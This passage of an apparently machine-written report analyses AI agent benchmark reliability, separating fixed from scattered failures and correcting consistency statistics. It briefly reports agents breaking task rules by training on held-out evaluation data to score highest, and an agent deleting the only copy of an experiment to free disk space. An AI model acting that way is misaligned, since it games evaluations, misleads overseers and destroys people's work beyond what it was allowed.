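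One example is a task from Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to change Django's Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. In two trials at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one trial and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first trial, the agent searched a single file, found the right class, and inserted the new method in a place that broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more widely, and solved the task.

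Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference in wording that grew into opposite outcomes. The sequence of events is consistent with this explanation, but a single pair of trials can't show that the wording mattered. In the unsuccessful trial, the agent still found the right file, and it made the mistake that caused the failure later, when it placed the method. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

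*Capable but Unreliable* offers some evidence that an agent's first move often matters little. It examined cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. Trials that began with a less common choice of tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% of all trials in these cases (the second figure is derived from the paper's counts). This doesn't rule out the explanation of the Django example, because the tasks involved many kinds of software and a first tool call is a coarser unit of comparison than a first search command. But it does suggest that the point where two texts first differ isn't necessarily where one of them goes wrong.

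The KTH researchers also expect longer tasks to show more variation, since an early difference can affect more later steps. This is plausible, but their experiment did not measure it.

### Which tasks fail again

The pass@k and pass^k figures from the same experiment show how often an agent fails the same tasks repeatedly. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its failures had been wholly fixed, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If they had been wholly scattered, with a 34.4% chance of success on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual results were well away from both extremes.

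Based on these figures, if the agent tried each task five times, it would be expected to solve 15.5% of tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time and have mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. About 72% of its failed trials would be on tasks it failed all five times (47.1 divided by the overall failure rate of 65.6).

Devstral-2 on nano-agent was better and steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so only 27.1% of tasks would be mixed. The paper doesn't give ICCs, but we can estimate them by assuming that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve often used for probabilities. This gives an ICC of about 0.6 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.7 for Devstral-2. Applying the formula in the previous section to the run-to-run standard deviations, 1.5 and 1.1 points, gives roughly 0.5 and 0.74. The two sets of estimates are close enough, given how rough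 those standard deviations are.

Devstral-2's success rate depended heavily on the scaffold. At temperature 0 it averaged 63.8% on nano-agent but only 35.4% on R2E-Gym. Given five attempts per task on R2E-Gym, it solved 60.3% of tasks at least once, which is 24.9 points above its average there and close to its average on nano-agent. (The paper's introduction describes the 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but it is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. DeepSWE-preview has a larger gap between pass@5 and pass^5, at 37.4 points.) The less suitable scaffold seems mostly to have made the model succeed less often, without making most of those tasks unsolvable. One possible reason is that R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per trial, while nano-agent allowed 500.

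These agents all used open-weight models, and the best of them solved less than two-thirds of the tasks. The scaffolds kept the complete history of each trial in the model's context. Many commercial agents instead summarize or discard old material as they work, which may add further variation.

#### Twenty-two models on Toolathlon

*Capable but Unreliable* covers more models but has fewer trials of each task. Its data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use 604 tools in 32 applications, from Gmail and Google Calendar to Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. A typical task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls. Twenty-two models attempted every task three times, and 2,286 pairs of model and task had three complete trials. The model always succeeded in 286 pairs (12.5%), always failed in 1,485 (65.0%), and had mixed results in 515 (22.5%).

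Of the mixed pairs, 267 had one success and 248 had two. Adding everything up gives 5,237 failed trials, of which 4,455, or 85%, were in pairs that always failed. After one failure, the chance that another trial of the same pair would also fail was 90%, compared with an average failure rate of 76%. The ICC comes to 0.58. If every pair had shared the same p, 54% of them would have had mixed results. (All of these figures are own arithmetic from the published counts.)

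The 85% is pooled across 22 models, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. The best model succeeded in only 38.6% of trials, and a very weak model adds many tasks that it always fails. Some of the concentration therefore reflects differences between models rather than between tasks for one model. Three trials are also too few to reveal many uncertain tasks, as in the ScienceIDE experiment, so a number of the 1,485 pairs would probably have become mixed with more attempts.

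In the paper, only 74 of the 108 tasks had three or more successful trials from all models combined. Each of the other 34 therefore had at most two successes in about 65 attempts, and these tasks must account for roughly 40% to 50% of the pairs that always failed (own arithmetic). They may be very hard or faulty, but either way, failing them is little evidence of an individual agent's weaknesses, since almost no model could do them.

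#### A steady agent and an unsteady one

*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested a much stronger agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, with OpenAI's Codex as the scaffold. The team picked 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks so that other agents' scores and ranking on the small set would resemble those on the full one, and ran each task with five different seeds.

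Astra solved 42 tasks in all five trials, two tasks in four trials, and six tasks in none. Those six tasks accounted for 30 of the 32 failures in 250 trials. The ICC is 0.93, and when Astra failed one trial of a task, it had a 94% chance of failing another, compared with an average failure rate of 13% (own arithmetic). Partial credit was also the same in every trial on 48 of the 50 tasks, including the six it never solved.

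The two tasks that failed only once both failed in the first run, which scored 87.6% with partial credit, while each of the other four runs scored 91.6%. This is weak evidence of a temporary fault during that run, because two isolated failures would fall in the same run out of five by chance 20% of the time.

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from two other companies, also reached exactly 91.6% on these 50 tasks at some of their settings. An obvious explanation is that all three models failed the same six tasks. If so, someone should check those tasks and their graders before attributing the failures to Astra.

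Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a faster connection between agent and desktop. It cut the usual wait between acting and receiving a screenshot from two or three seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, so the screenshot could show the screen before a menu or dialog box had opened. The mean success rate barely changed, from 87.2% to 86.8%, but the number of mixed tasks rose from two to five. Astra now solved 40 tasks in every trial, four tasks in four trials, one in a single trial and five in none. The five it never solved accounted for 25 of its 33 failures. The extra variation may have come from screenshots that were sometimes out of date, though three more mixed tasks are too few to be sure that the connection made any difference.

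GLM-5.1 produced nearly the opposite pattern when Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested it on *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants from the software company Explyt. The benchmark has 16 programming scenarios based on interviews with programmers and records of how customers used Explyt's product. A language model plays the user in each scenario, once as a relaxed person who seldom helps and once as an irritable one, which makes 32 combinations. The team ran GLM-5.1 in Explyt's own assistant five times and checked the results automatically, for example by running the project's tests.

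The agent passed 15 of the 32 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, with one to four successes each. The combination that always failed accounted for only five of the 44 failed trials. The ICC is 0.36, and a second attempt after a failure would fail 53% of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 27.5% (own arithmetic). So GLM-5.1's failures weren't randomly spread over the benchmark, but most of them were on combinations it passed at least once.

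The overall score barely reflected this variation. AgentLens combines the automatic checks with five ratings by a language model into a quality index from 0 to 100. Over the five runs, the index had a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.9. The ratings were steadier than the checks, which make up just a sixth of the index. The variation is concentrated in half of the benchmark, though Podivilov and colleagues describe this half as "a small set of unstable points".

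The developers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected it to complete many scenarios but perform inconsistently, so their result may not be typical of coding assistants. The 32 combinations are also not independent tasks, because each scenario appears twice, with a different user each time.

#### The counts side by side

The table compares the experiments with enough published data to divide tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solved. For the two KTH agents, the shares are estimates for five trials, based on the results of ten.

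| Study and agent | Tasks | Trials per task | Mean success | Always solved | Mixed | Never solved | Mixed if all failures were scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues: DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 500 | 10, shares for 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% | 87% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues: Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 500 | 10, shares for 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 89% |
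| *Capable but Unreliable*: 22 models pooled | 2,286 pairs | 3 | 23.6% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 54% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra, standard connection | 50 | 5 | 87.2% | 84% | 4% | 12% | 50% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra, fast connection | 50 | 5 | 86.8% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Podivilov and colleagues: GLM-5.1 in Explyt's assistant | 32 | 5 | 72.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 80% |

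The last column (own arithmetic) gives the share of mixed tasks that wholly scattered failures would produce, since that share depends partly on the number of trials and the mean. An agent that succeeds 87% of the time will have fewer mixed tasks than one that succeeds half the time, even if each agent's p is the same on every task. In every row, the observed share is well below the expected one. All the agents therefore tended to fail on particular tasks, but the strength of this tendency varied a great deal, from Astra, with 4% mixed tasks against an expected 50%, to GLM-5.1, with 50% against an expected 80%.

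The contrast between Toolathlon and AgentLens would remain if every experiment had only three trials. With three trials, GLM-5.1 would on average have mixed results on 38% of the combinations, and 31% of its failures would be on combinations that failed every time, compared with 85% for Toolathlon.

These results don't show why Astra was so much steadier than GLM-5.1. Astra is a stronger model, but it also worked alone on short desktop tasks. GLM-5.1 had to satisfy several checks at once and deal with a simulated user whose messages changed from trial to trial. Running both agents on both benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

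### Do stronger agents fail more consistently?

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from Devstral-2's narrower gap between pass@5 and pass^5 that better agents are more consistent. Astra, which had the fewest mixed results in the ScienceIDE experiment, fits this conclusion. GLM-5.1 fits less well because it had a higher mean than Devstral-2 and a much larger share of mixed tasks, although the two were tested on different benchmarks.

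Mustahsan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they ran several models on the same questions up to 64 times each. The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has three levels of difficulty and requires an agent to reason, calculate and use tools. FRAMES requires it to combine facts from several documents. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last two columns are this report's calculations from the published accuracies and ICCs.

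| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance | Repeat-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 | 90% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 | 86% |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 | 92% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 | 86% |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 | 95% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 | 84% |
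| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.06 | 83% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.09 | 61% |

On GAIA, GPT-5 had higher accuracy and a higher ICC at every level. On FRAMES, its accuracy was again higher, but its ICC was much lower, and was the lowest of the eight models that Mustahsan and colleagues tested. They infer that a more capable agent can be less stable.

This is correct but incomplete. GPT-5's within-task variance on FRAMES was also higher, but the low ICC also reflects an improvement, because GPT-5 had far fewer persistent failures. For a random FRAMES question, the chance that two trials would both fail was 30% for GPT-4o and 14% for GPT-5, while the chance that exactly one would fail rose from 12% to 18%. A larger share of GPT-5's failures were therefore scattered. A user who could try again after a wrong answer would benefit from switching to GPT-5, both because it fails less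 often and because a second attempt is more likely to work.

The reverse problem occurs on the hardest GAIA questions, Level 3. Mustahsan and colleagues say that GPT-5 was dramatically more consistent than GPT-4o on these questions, citing an ICC twice as high. Yet GPT-5's within-task variance was also about twice as high, so two trials of the same question disagreed about 18% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed 93% of its trials, so two trials of the same question rarely had different outcomes.

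The FRAMES result is tentative because the team used only 50 of the benchmark's 824 questions, and the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap (69% to 86% for GPT-5 and 52% to 75% for GPT-4o). The 120-second time limit may also have turned some slow but correct trials into failures.

Across a larger group of models, accuracy was a poor predictor of the ICC. Seven models answered the same 50 GAIA questions with accuracies from 13% to 59%, but their ICCs all fell between 0.67 and 0.77. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.745, and the less accurate Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of 0.756. A difference of 0.011 on 50 questions is much too small to support the paper's claim that capability and consistency conflict. Only some of the models had web search, so the comparison partly reflects differences in tools.

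#### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy had risen much more. The leading companies' models were similarly reliable, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one developer. The researchers say the areas most in need of work are consistency and agents' ability to predict their own failures.

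This finding concerns reliability in a broad sense, so it doesn't prove that failures have remained as scattered as before. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself the average of three scores, for outcomes, the sequence of actions, and the use of resources such as time and money. Only outcome consistency concerns repeated success or failure, and it makes up a ninth of the overall score.

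An agent can have perfectly consistent outcomes and still score lower on other measures of consistency. In the CUA-Speedrun experiment, Astra succeeded in cleaning up a list of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five trials, but it needed seven, six, five, six and two batches of actions. In the two-batch trial it entered one formula for all the rows at once, and in the seven-batch trial it worked through them in stages. Outcome consistency for this task is 1. If batches were the only resource counted, resource consistency would be about 0.7 (own calculation). A company that has to audit what its agents do may care about this variation, but it is unrelated to whether failures are fixed or scattered.

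Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent gets better. On the Level 3 GAIA questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.83 for consistency and GPT-5 about 0.63, because GPT-4o failed so reliably. If some of the 15 models went from always failing hard tasks to occasionally solving them, their consistency scores would have fallen as a result. Comparing the 15 models therefore requires both their accuracies and the corrected scores in the ICML version.

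### Many trials of a single task

The experiments described so far covered many tasks with few trials, apart from the 64 trials of Mustahsan and colleagues. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) instead ran many trials of a single task. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored the results on a million flights that the agents never saw, using the AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, a perfect program would score 1, and the original program scored 0.7148.

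Pairing each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) gave six agents. Each agent ran 52 trials with the same data, instructions and computing budget. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the standard deviation between trials of the same agent was typically 0.0107. Differences between agents explain only about 8% of the variance in the scores (own calculation, leaving out ten trials that broke the task's rules). Measurement error was only about 0.0005, too small to account for the variation between trials.

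Comparisons based on small samples were therefore unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the average of three trials from one agent with the average of three from another that used the same model. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, so in the closest cases, using three trials per agent to pick the better one on this task would have been little more accurate than guessing.

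The scores here are continuous, so the same trials can be judged against different pass marks, which pass-or-fail results don't allow. If an agent only had to beat the original program, all 302 trials that followed the rules would pass. With a pass mark of 0.74, each of the six agents would pass in some trials and fail in others. With a pass mark of 0.77, none of the trials would pass, because the best score was 0.7695. The same trials could thus appear as reliable success, scattered failure or fixed failure, depending on where the benchmark's designers set the pass mark. A very strict grader may turn a small, harmless variation in quality into a mixture of passes and failures, or hide a large variation behind identical failures.

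In five of the ten trials that broke the rules, the agent's program learned from flights that the instructions had set aside for evaluation. In the other five, the program calculated features from the whole batch of flights that it was supposed to predict one by one. None of the agents had access to the hidden flights, but these ten trials produced the seven highest scores in the experiment, the best of which was 0.8293. If the pass mark were 0.77 and the grader checked only the score, a few trials would pass and many would fail. An evaluator would then classify the task as mixed and conclude that the agents could solve it on a lucky attempt, even though every success depended on breaking the rules.

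## How many trials does it take to call a task a fixed failure?

Most of the experiments above used three or five trials per task, so "never solved" meant no success in those few attempts. An agent can fail that often on a task that it sometimes solves. If its success rate p is 0.2, the chance of failing all three trials is 0.8³, or 51%. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would on average yield 51 apparent fixed failures after three trials, 33 after five and 11 after ten.

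### What a string of failures rules out

The chance of n failures in n independent trials is (1−p)^n, which falls as p rises. We can therefore ask how large p must be before so many failures become a 1-in-20 event. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any larger p would produce an unbroken string of failures less than 5% of the time, so this value is a one-sided 95% upper bound on p. The table, calculated for this report, shows how slowly the bound falls as the number of trials grows.

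| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 8 | 31% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 32 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 5% | under 0.001% |

The usual standard error does not reflect this uncertainty when an agent has failed every trial. It is the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials, so it is zero when p is zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a standard error of zero does not show that the true probability of success is zero.

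*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems such as scheduling and routing, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold three times on each of 107 tasks. The agent solved 14 tasks every time, had mixed results on 33 and never solved 60 (totals derived from the published counts). Taken alone, the results for each of those 60 tasks are compatible with any p up to 63%. The same limit applies to each of the 1,485 Toolathlon pairs that always failed. The limit is 45% for the six tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in five trials and the one combination that GLM-5.1 never solved. Likewise, five successes in five trials are compatible with a p as low as 55%.

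The number of trials needed depends on what counts as a fixed failure. Trials alone cannot prove that p, the agent's chance of success, is exactly zero, although finding a defect in the task sometimes can. Ruling out a p of 0.1 or more with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.05 or more takes 59. If the evaluator allows one success, ruling out a p of 0.1 or more at the same confidence takes 46 trials.

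### Few trials exaggerate the differences between tasks

Small numbers of trials also distort measures that cover the whole benchmark. A task's observed success rate equals p plus a chance error, and the variance of that error is p(1−p)/n. Across tasks the two variances add up:

variance of observed success rates = between-task variance + within-task variance / n

For Agent B, the second term is 0.24/5, or 0.048, which accounts for all of the variance in its observed rates.

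The ICC formula of Mustahsan and colleagues leaves this second term in, so its results are too high when n is small. If r is the ICC by their formula, then

1 − r = (1 − ICC) / (1 + (1 − ICC)/n)

and solving for the true ICC gives the correction

1 − ICC = (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − r)/n)

The paper reports r for several numbers of trials, from two to 64, so we can check how much of the change is bias. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, r fell from 0.648 at two trials to 0.561 at 64. If only the bias had changed, r would have been about 0.64 at two trials, very close to the reported value. The next table applies the correction to all six combinations of model and level. The last two columns are our own calculations.

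| GAIA level and agent | Reported, 2 trials | Reported, 64 trials | Corrected, 2 trials | Corrected, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.558 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.199 | 0.296 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.686 | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.627 |

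In five of the six rows, the corrected value from two trials is within 0.015 of the corrected value from 64. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the corrected value rises with more trials, the opposite of what the bias would produce. Chance is a likely explanation, because with 26 questions and a 6.6% success rate, two trials per question would produce only three or four successes in total.

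Mustahsan and colleagues recognize that using only a few trials overestimates the variance between questions. But they treat the fall in r as convergence, and advise 8 to 16 trials for the easier GAIA levels and about 32 for Level 3. With the correction, two trials per task already give an ICC that is about right on average, which removes most of the reason for this advice.

More trials still make the estimate more precise, but the gains shrink. For GPT-4o on the 53 Level 1 questions, the standard error of a corrected ICC would be about 0.14 with two trials, 0.08 with eight and 0.06 with 64 (own calculation, assuming the values of p follow a beta distribution). Eight trials are therefore a reasonable choice, and increasing to 64 adds little precision. The same paper recommends a standard error of at most 0.03, which would take more than 200 questions like these even with unlimited trials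 of each.

The correction also matters when comparing studies with different numbers of trials. Mustahsan and colleagues ran another agent, o4-mini deep research, only eight times per question and noticed that its ICCs, 0.664 on FRAMES and 0.621 on GAIA, were as high as many of their other results. Correcting for bias lowers them only to 0.65 and 0.60, so bias explains little of why they are that high.

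### Outcome consistency has the same bias

Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency, (2p−1)², from the success rates observed in five trials, so their scores are too high as well. If an agent has an even chance of passing a task, the true value is 0. But five trials cannot split evenly, so the observed value is 0.04 if they split three to two, 0.36 if they split four to one and 1 if all five agree. These splits have chances of 20, 10 and 2 in 32, so the observed value averages 0.2.

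In general, the expected score is the true score plus (1 − true score)/n. With five trials, a published score x corresponds to a corrected score of (5x − 1)/4. A published 0.7 becomes about 0.63, and a published 0.9 becomes about 0.88.

Rabanser and colleagues state that they use the biased variance. The bias doesn't change how their 15 models rank on outcome consistency, because every model had five trials per task, but it shrinks the gaps between models to four-fifths of their true size. They conclude that outcome consistency is low for all the models, and correcting the bias strengthens this conclusion because it lowers every score that was below 1.

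### Borrowing information from other tasks

The upper bounds in the first table are based only on each task's own trials, but an agent's results on other tasks are also evidence. Astra rarely had mixed results, so it probably cannot do a task that it fails five times. GLM-5.1 often had mixed results, so five failures in a row could more easily be bad luck.

A hierarchical model turns this reasoning into numbers. It has two levels: each task's p comes from a distribution across tasks, and the number of successes follows from p and the number of trials. Milletarì and Kundu leave the shape of the distribution open, since their results need only its mean and variance. If we choose a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, the result is the beta-binomial model. After c successes in n trials, its estimate for a task is

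estimated p = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

This is equivalent to starting each task with *a* successes and *b* failures already on record. Both numbers are calculated from the benchmark's mean, *m*, and its corrected ICC, using *a* + *b* = 1/ICC − 1 and *a* = *m*(*a* + *b*).

GLM-5.1 had a mean of 72.5% and an ICC of 0.36, so a is about 1.29 and b about 0.49. For the combination it failed all five times, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is 1.29/6.78, or 19%. Astra had a mean of 87.2% and an ICC of 0.93, so a is about 0.07 and b about 0.01, and the estimate for each of its six unsolved tasks is only about 1%. The same five failures therefore lead to very different conclusions. The statistical model also fits the counts that Podivilov and colleagues observed fairly well. It predicts that GLM-5.1 would solve 13.7 combinations every time, 16.6 sometimes and 1.8 never, compared with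 the actual 15, 16 and 1 (all own arithmetic).

We can use the model to predict how many labels would change with more trials. A beta distribution with a of 0.30 and b of 0.78 reproduces the counts from *ORAgentBench*. According to this distribution, if the agent tried each of the 60 unsolved tasks seven more times, it would solve about 17 of them at least once, so more than a quarter of the apparent fixed failures would turn out to be mixed tasks.

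Such predictions depend on the shape of the distribution. A beta distribution spreads p smoothly and puts no group of tasks at exactly zero. If some tasks are broken, the beta model will overestimate their success rates and may underestimate those of difficult but solvable tasks. A few trials per task can't establish whether there is a group at zero.

Pooling also assumes that, before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect one task to be harder than another. *ORAgentBench* labels its tasks by difficulty. The agent never solved 14 of the 32 easy tasks and 23 of the 34 hard ones, and it solved seven easy tasks every time but only one hard task. An unsolved easy task should therefore get a higher estimate than an unsolved hard one, which fitting a separate distribution to each group would provide. Milletarì and Kundu add that the distribution depends on both the agent and the mix of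 tasks, so an evaluator can't reuse a and b from one benchmark on another.

### Adding trials where they are needed

Many tasks don't need 29 trials, because a single success shows that p is not zero. Evaluators can run the whole benchmark a few times and then repeat only the tasks that have not yet succeeded. Running each of the 107 tasks in *ORAgentBench* 29 times would take 3,103 trials. Three complete runs, followed by 26 more trials of each of the 60 unsolved tasks, would take 1,881, or fewer if evaluators stop testing each task at its first success. Some labels would still be wrong. A task with a p of 0.1 has about a 5% chance of failing all 29 trials, so on average about two out of 40 such tasks would look like fixed failures.

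Unequal numbers of trials can bias the mean by giving heavily tested tasks too much weight. Suppose an agent solves one task in all five trials and fails another in all 25. It has succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, or 17%, but its average success rate over the two tasks is 50%. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) averages over tasks instead of raw trials so that tasks the robot retries more often don't dominate the score.

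Averaging over tasks doesn't remove the other bias, which arises when earlier results determine the number of trials. The robotics paper proves that its average is unbiased when the number of trials is fixed in advance. Suppose instead an evaluator retries each task once after a failure and stops after a success. If p is 0.5, the observed success rate is 1 half of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. The average is 0.625, 12.5 percentage points too high.

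The simplest remedy is to calculate the mean and the ICC from the initial complete runs only, and to use the extra trials only to label tasks. If the evaluator picked a task because it had failed three times, a fixed number of fresh trials gives an unbiased estimate of p, whereas the first three trials make the task look worse. A hierarchical model can combine both sets of trials if the decision to continue depended only on recorded results, because the stopping rule then doesn't affect how the likelihood varies with p. But the estimated mean will then depend on the assumed distribution.

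### Are the trials independent?

All these calculations assume that trials of the same task are independent. Suppose an agent always solves a task when its search service is working, but an evaluator runs all five trials during an outage. The five failures then provide no more evidence than one. A cache can have a similar effect, because an agent that receives stored results from an earlier trial is more likely to repeat that trial's outcome. Trials that start at the same time also share the same server load.

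The order of the trials determines how a temporary fault appears in the results. If an evaluator finishes all trials of one task before starting the next, an outage will hit a few tasks repeatedly and cause what look like fixed failures. If the evaluator runs the complete benchmark each time, the same outage will hit many tasks once each and lower the score of one run. Complete runs spread over several hours or days are therefore safer, as long as they don't extend over months in which the tasks might change.

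*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes checking for hidden dependence by comparing pass^k with the mean success rate raised to the power k, and investigating if pass^k is much larger. But ordinary differences between tasks produce the same gap, as they did for Agent C, so a large gap is normal on any benchmark with both easy and hard tasks.

A more specific test compares the observed variance of run scores with the variance that the earlier formula predicts for independent trials. Multiplying the ratio of observed to predicted variance by one less than the number of runs gives Cochran's Q. If the trials are independent and there are enough mixed tasks, Q follows a chi-squared distribution, so an unusually large value suggests that something affected many tasks in the same run.

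The SWE-bench Verified experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows no sign of such a cause. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, a beta-binomial model fitted to the published pass@5 and pass^5 predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points between runs, and the observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the model predicts 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1 (own arithmetic). But this test isn't very sensitive, because with only ten runs, chance alone would put the observed standard deviation anywhere between about 0.55 and 1.45 times the predicted one in 95% of experiments. A shared disturbance that shifted DeepSWE-preview's run scores by a standard deviation of one point could easily go undetected.

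*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper on software for testing small coding agents, reports a direct test. An unchanged agent based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B model attempted the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four trials per task in each. The sessions differed by six successes out of 512 trials, or 1.17 percentage points. Over both sessions, the agent solved 10 tasks in all eight trials, never solved 83 and had mixed results on 35. If trials were independent, 35 mixed tasks would produce a standard deviation of roughly six to nine successes in the difference between sessions (own arithmetic), so a difference of six is unremarkable.

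This result doesn't carry over to every benchmark. Nguyen ran each trial in a fresh container without network access, which rules out interference from web services and from files left by earlier trials. Agents that search the live web don't have this protection. The two sessions also provide only one comparison, and a disturbance could have affected both equally.

Comparing run scores will not reveal a cache that acts on each task separately. If every later trial simply repeated the first result, the predicted and observed variance in run scores would both be zero, so they would agree. To detect such a cache, evaluators can run some trials in the same session and others in separate sessions, clearing the cache between sessions. If two trials of a task agree more often within a session than between sessions, trials in the same session share something other than the task.

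Runs can also lose their independence when evaluators choose which ones to analyze. In *ORAgentBench*, two of the three runs came from one job, and the third was the stored run whose results were closest to those in the paper's main table. A run chosen for its typical score isn't a random repetition, and including it tends to make the agent's scores look steadier than they are.

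## What can be done about fixed failures, and what about scattered ones?

Agent F, from the first section, always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while Agent S has a 0.6 chance of solving each task. Suppose a developer gives each agent three attempts per task, and a perfect checker picks out a successful attempt whenever there is one. Agent F still scores 60%. Agent S misses a task only if all three attempts fail, so its score rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. But if an agent has to succeed three times in a row, because three customers make the same request, Agent F does so on 60% of tasks and Agent S on 0.6³, or 21.6%.

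Retries therefore remove most of Agent S's failures and none of Agent F's. To improve Agent F, someone has to change the agent, its tools or the task.

### Imperfect checkers and irreversible actions

Outside a benchmark, the checker is usually another language model or a partial test, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also accepts 30% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first result it accepts. If the checker's errors are independent between attempts, the outcomes per 100 tasks are as follows (own arithmetic):

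| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, one attempt | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Agent F, up to three attempts | 60 | 26 | 14 |
| Agent S, up to three attempts | 82 | 16 | 2 |

Agent S still gains, but even unlimited attempts would take it only to 83, because the checker sometimes accepts a wrong result before the agent produces a right one. Agent F gains nothing, and retrying more than doubles the number of wrong results that reach users, because each retry of a task it can't solve is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong result.

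Real checkers have clear weaknesses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Choosing between attempts is easier, because the checker only has to judge whether a run succeeded, but every model was biased towards either rejecting good runs or missing failures.

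The team then trained a small checker called Scout on human-labelled runs and used it to pick the best of several attempts. This raised success by 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench (to 90.2%), but by only 2.4 points on SWE-bench (to 78.0%) and 3.1 points on BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks (to 53.2%). A small gain could mean that Scout chose badly, or that most of the remaining failures were fixed, so there was no successful attempt to pick. Comparing each score with pass@k for the same attempts would distinguish between the two explanations.

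Like a wrongly accepted result, an irreversible action limits retries because it ends the task. If 30% of failed attempts did something irreversible, the figures in the table would apply unchanged, with the middle column showing the damage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that in one of τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 made a purchase with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. Damage can also occur in runs that the benchmark scores as solved. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

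Such actions have to be checked before they are carried out. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a rule check placed between the agent and the booking system in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's airline system does not enforce its own cancellation rules. In 100 conversations, no change that broke the rules went through, and the check allowed all 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. The second result is more informative, because violations were counted using the same ruleset that the check enforced, so there should have been none. A rule check can't stop a mistake that the rules permit, such as booking the wrong one of two valid flights.

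### Why does the task always fail?

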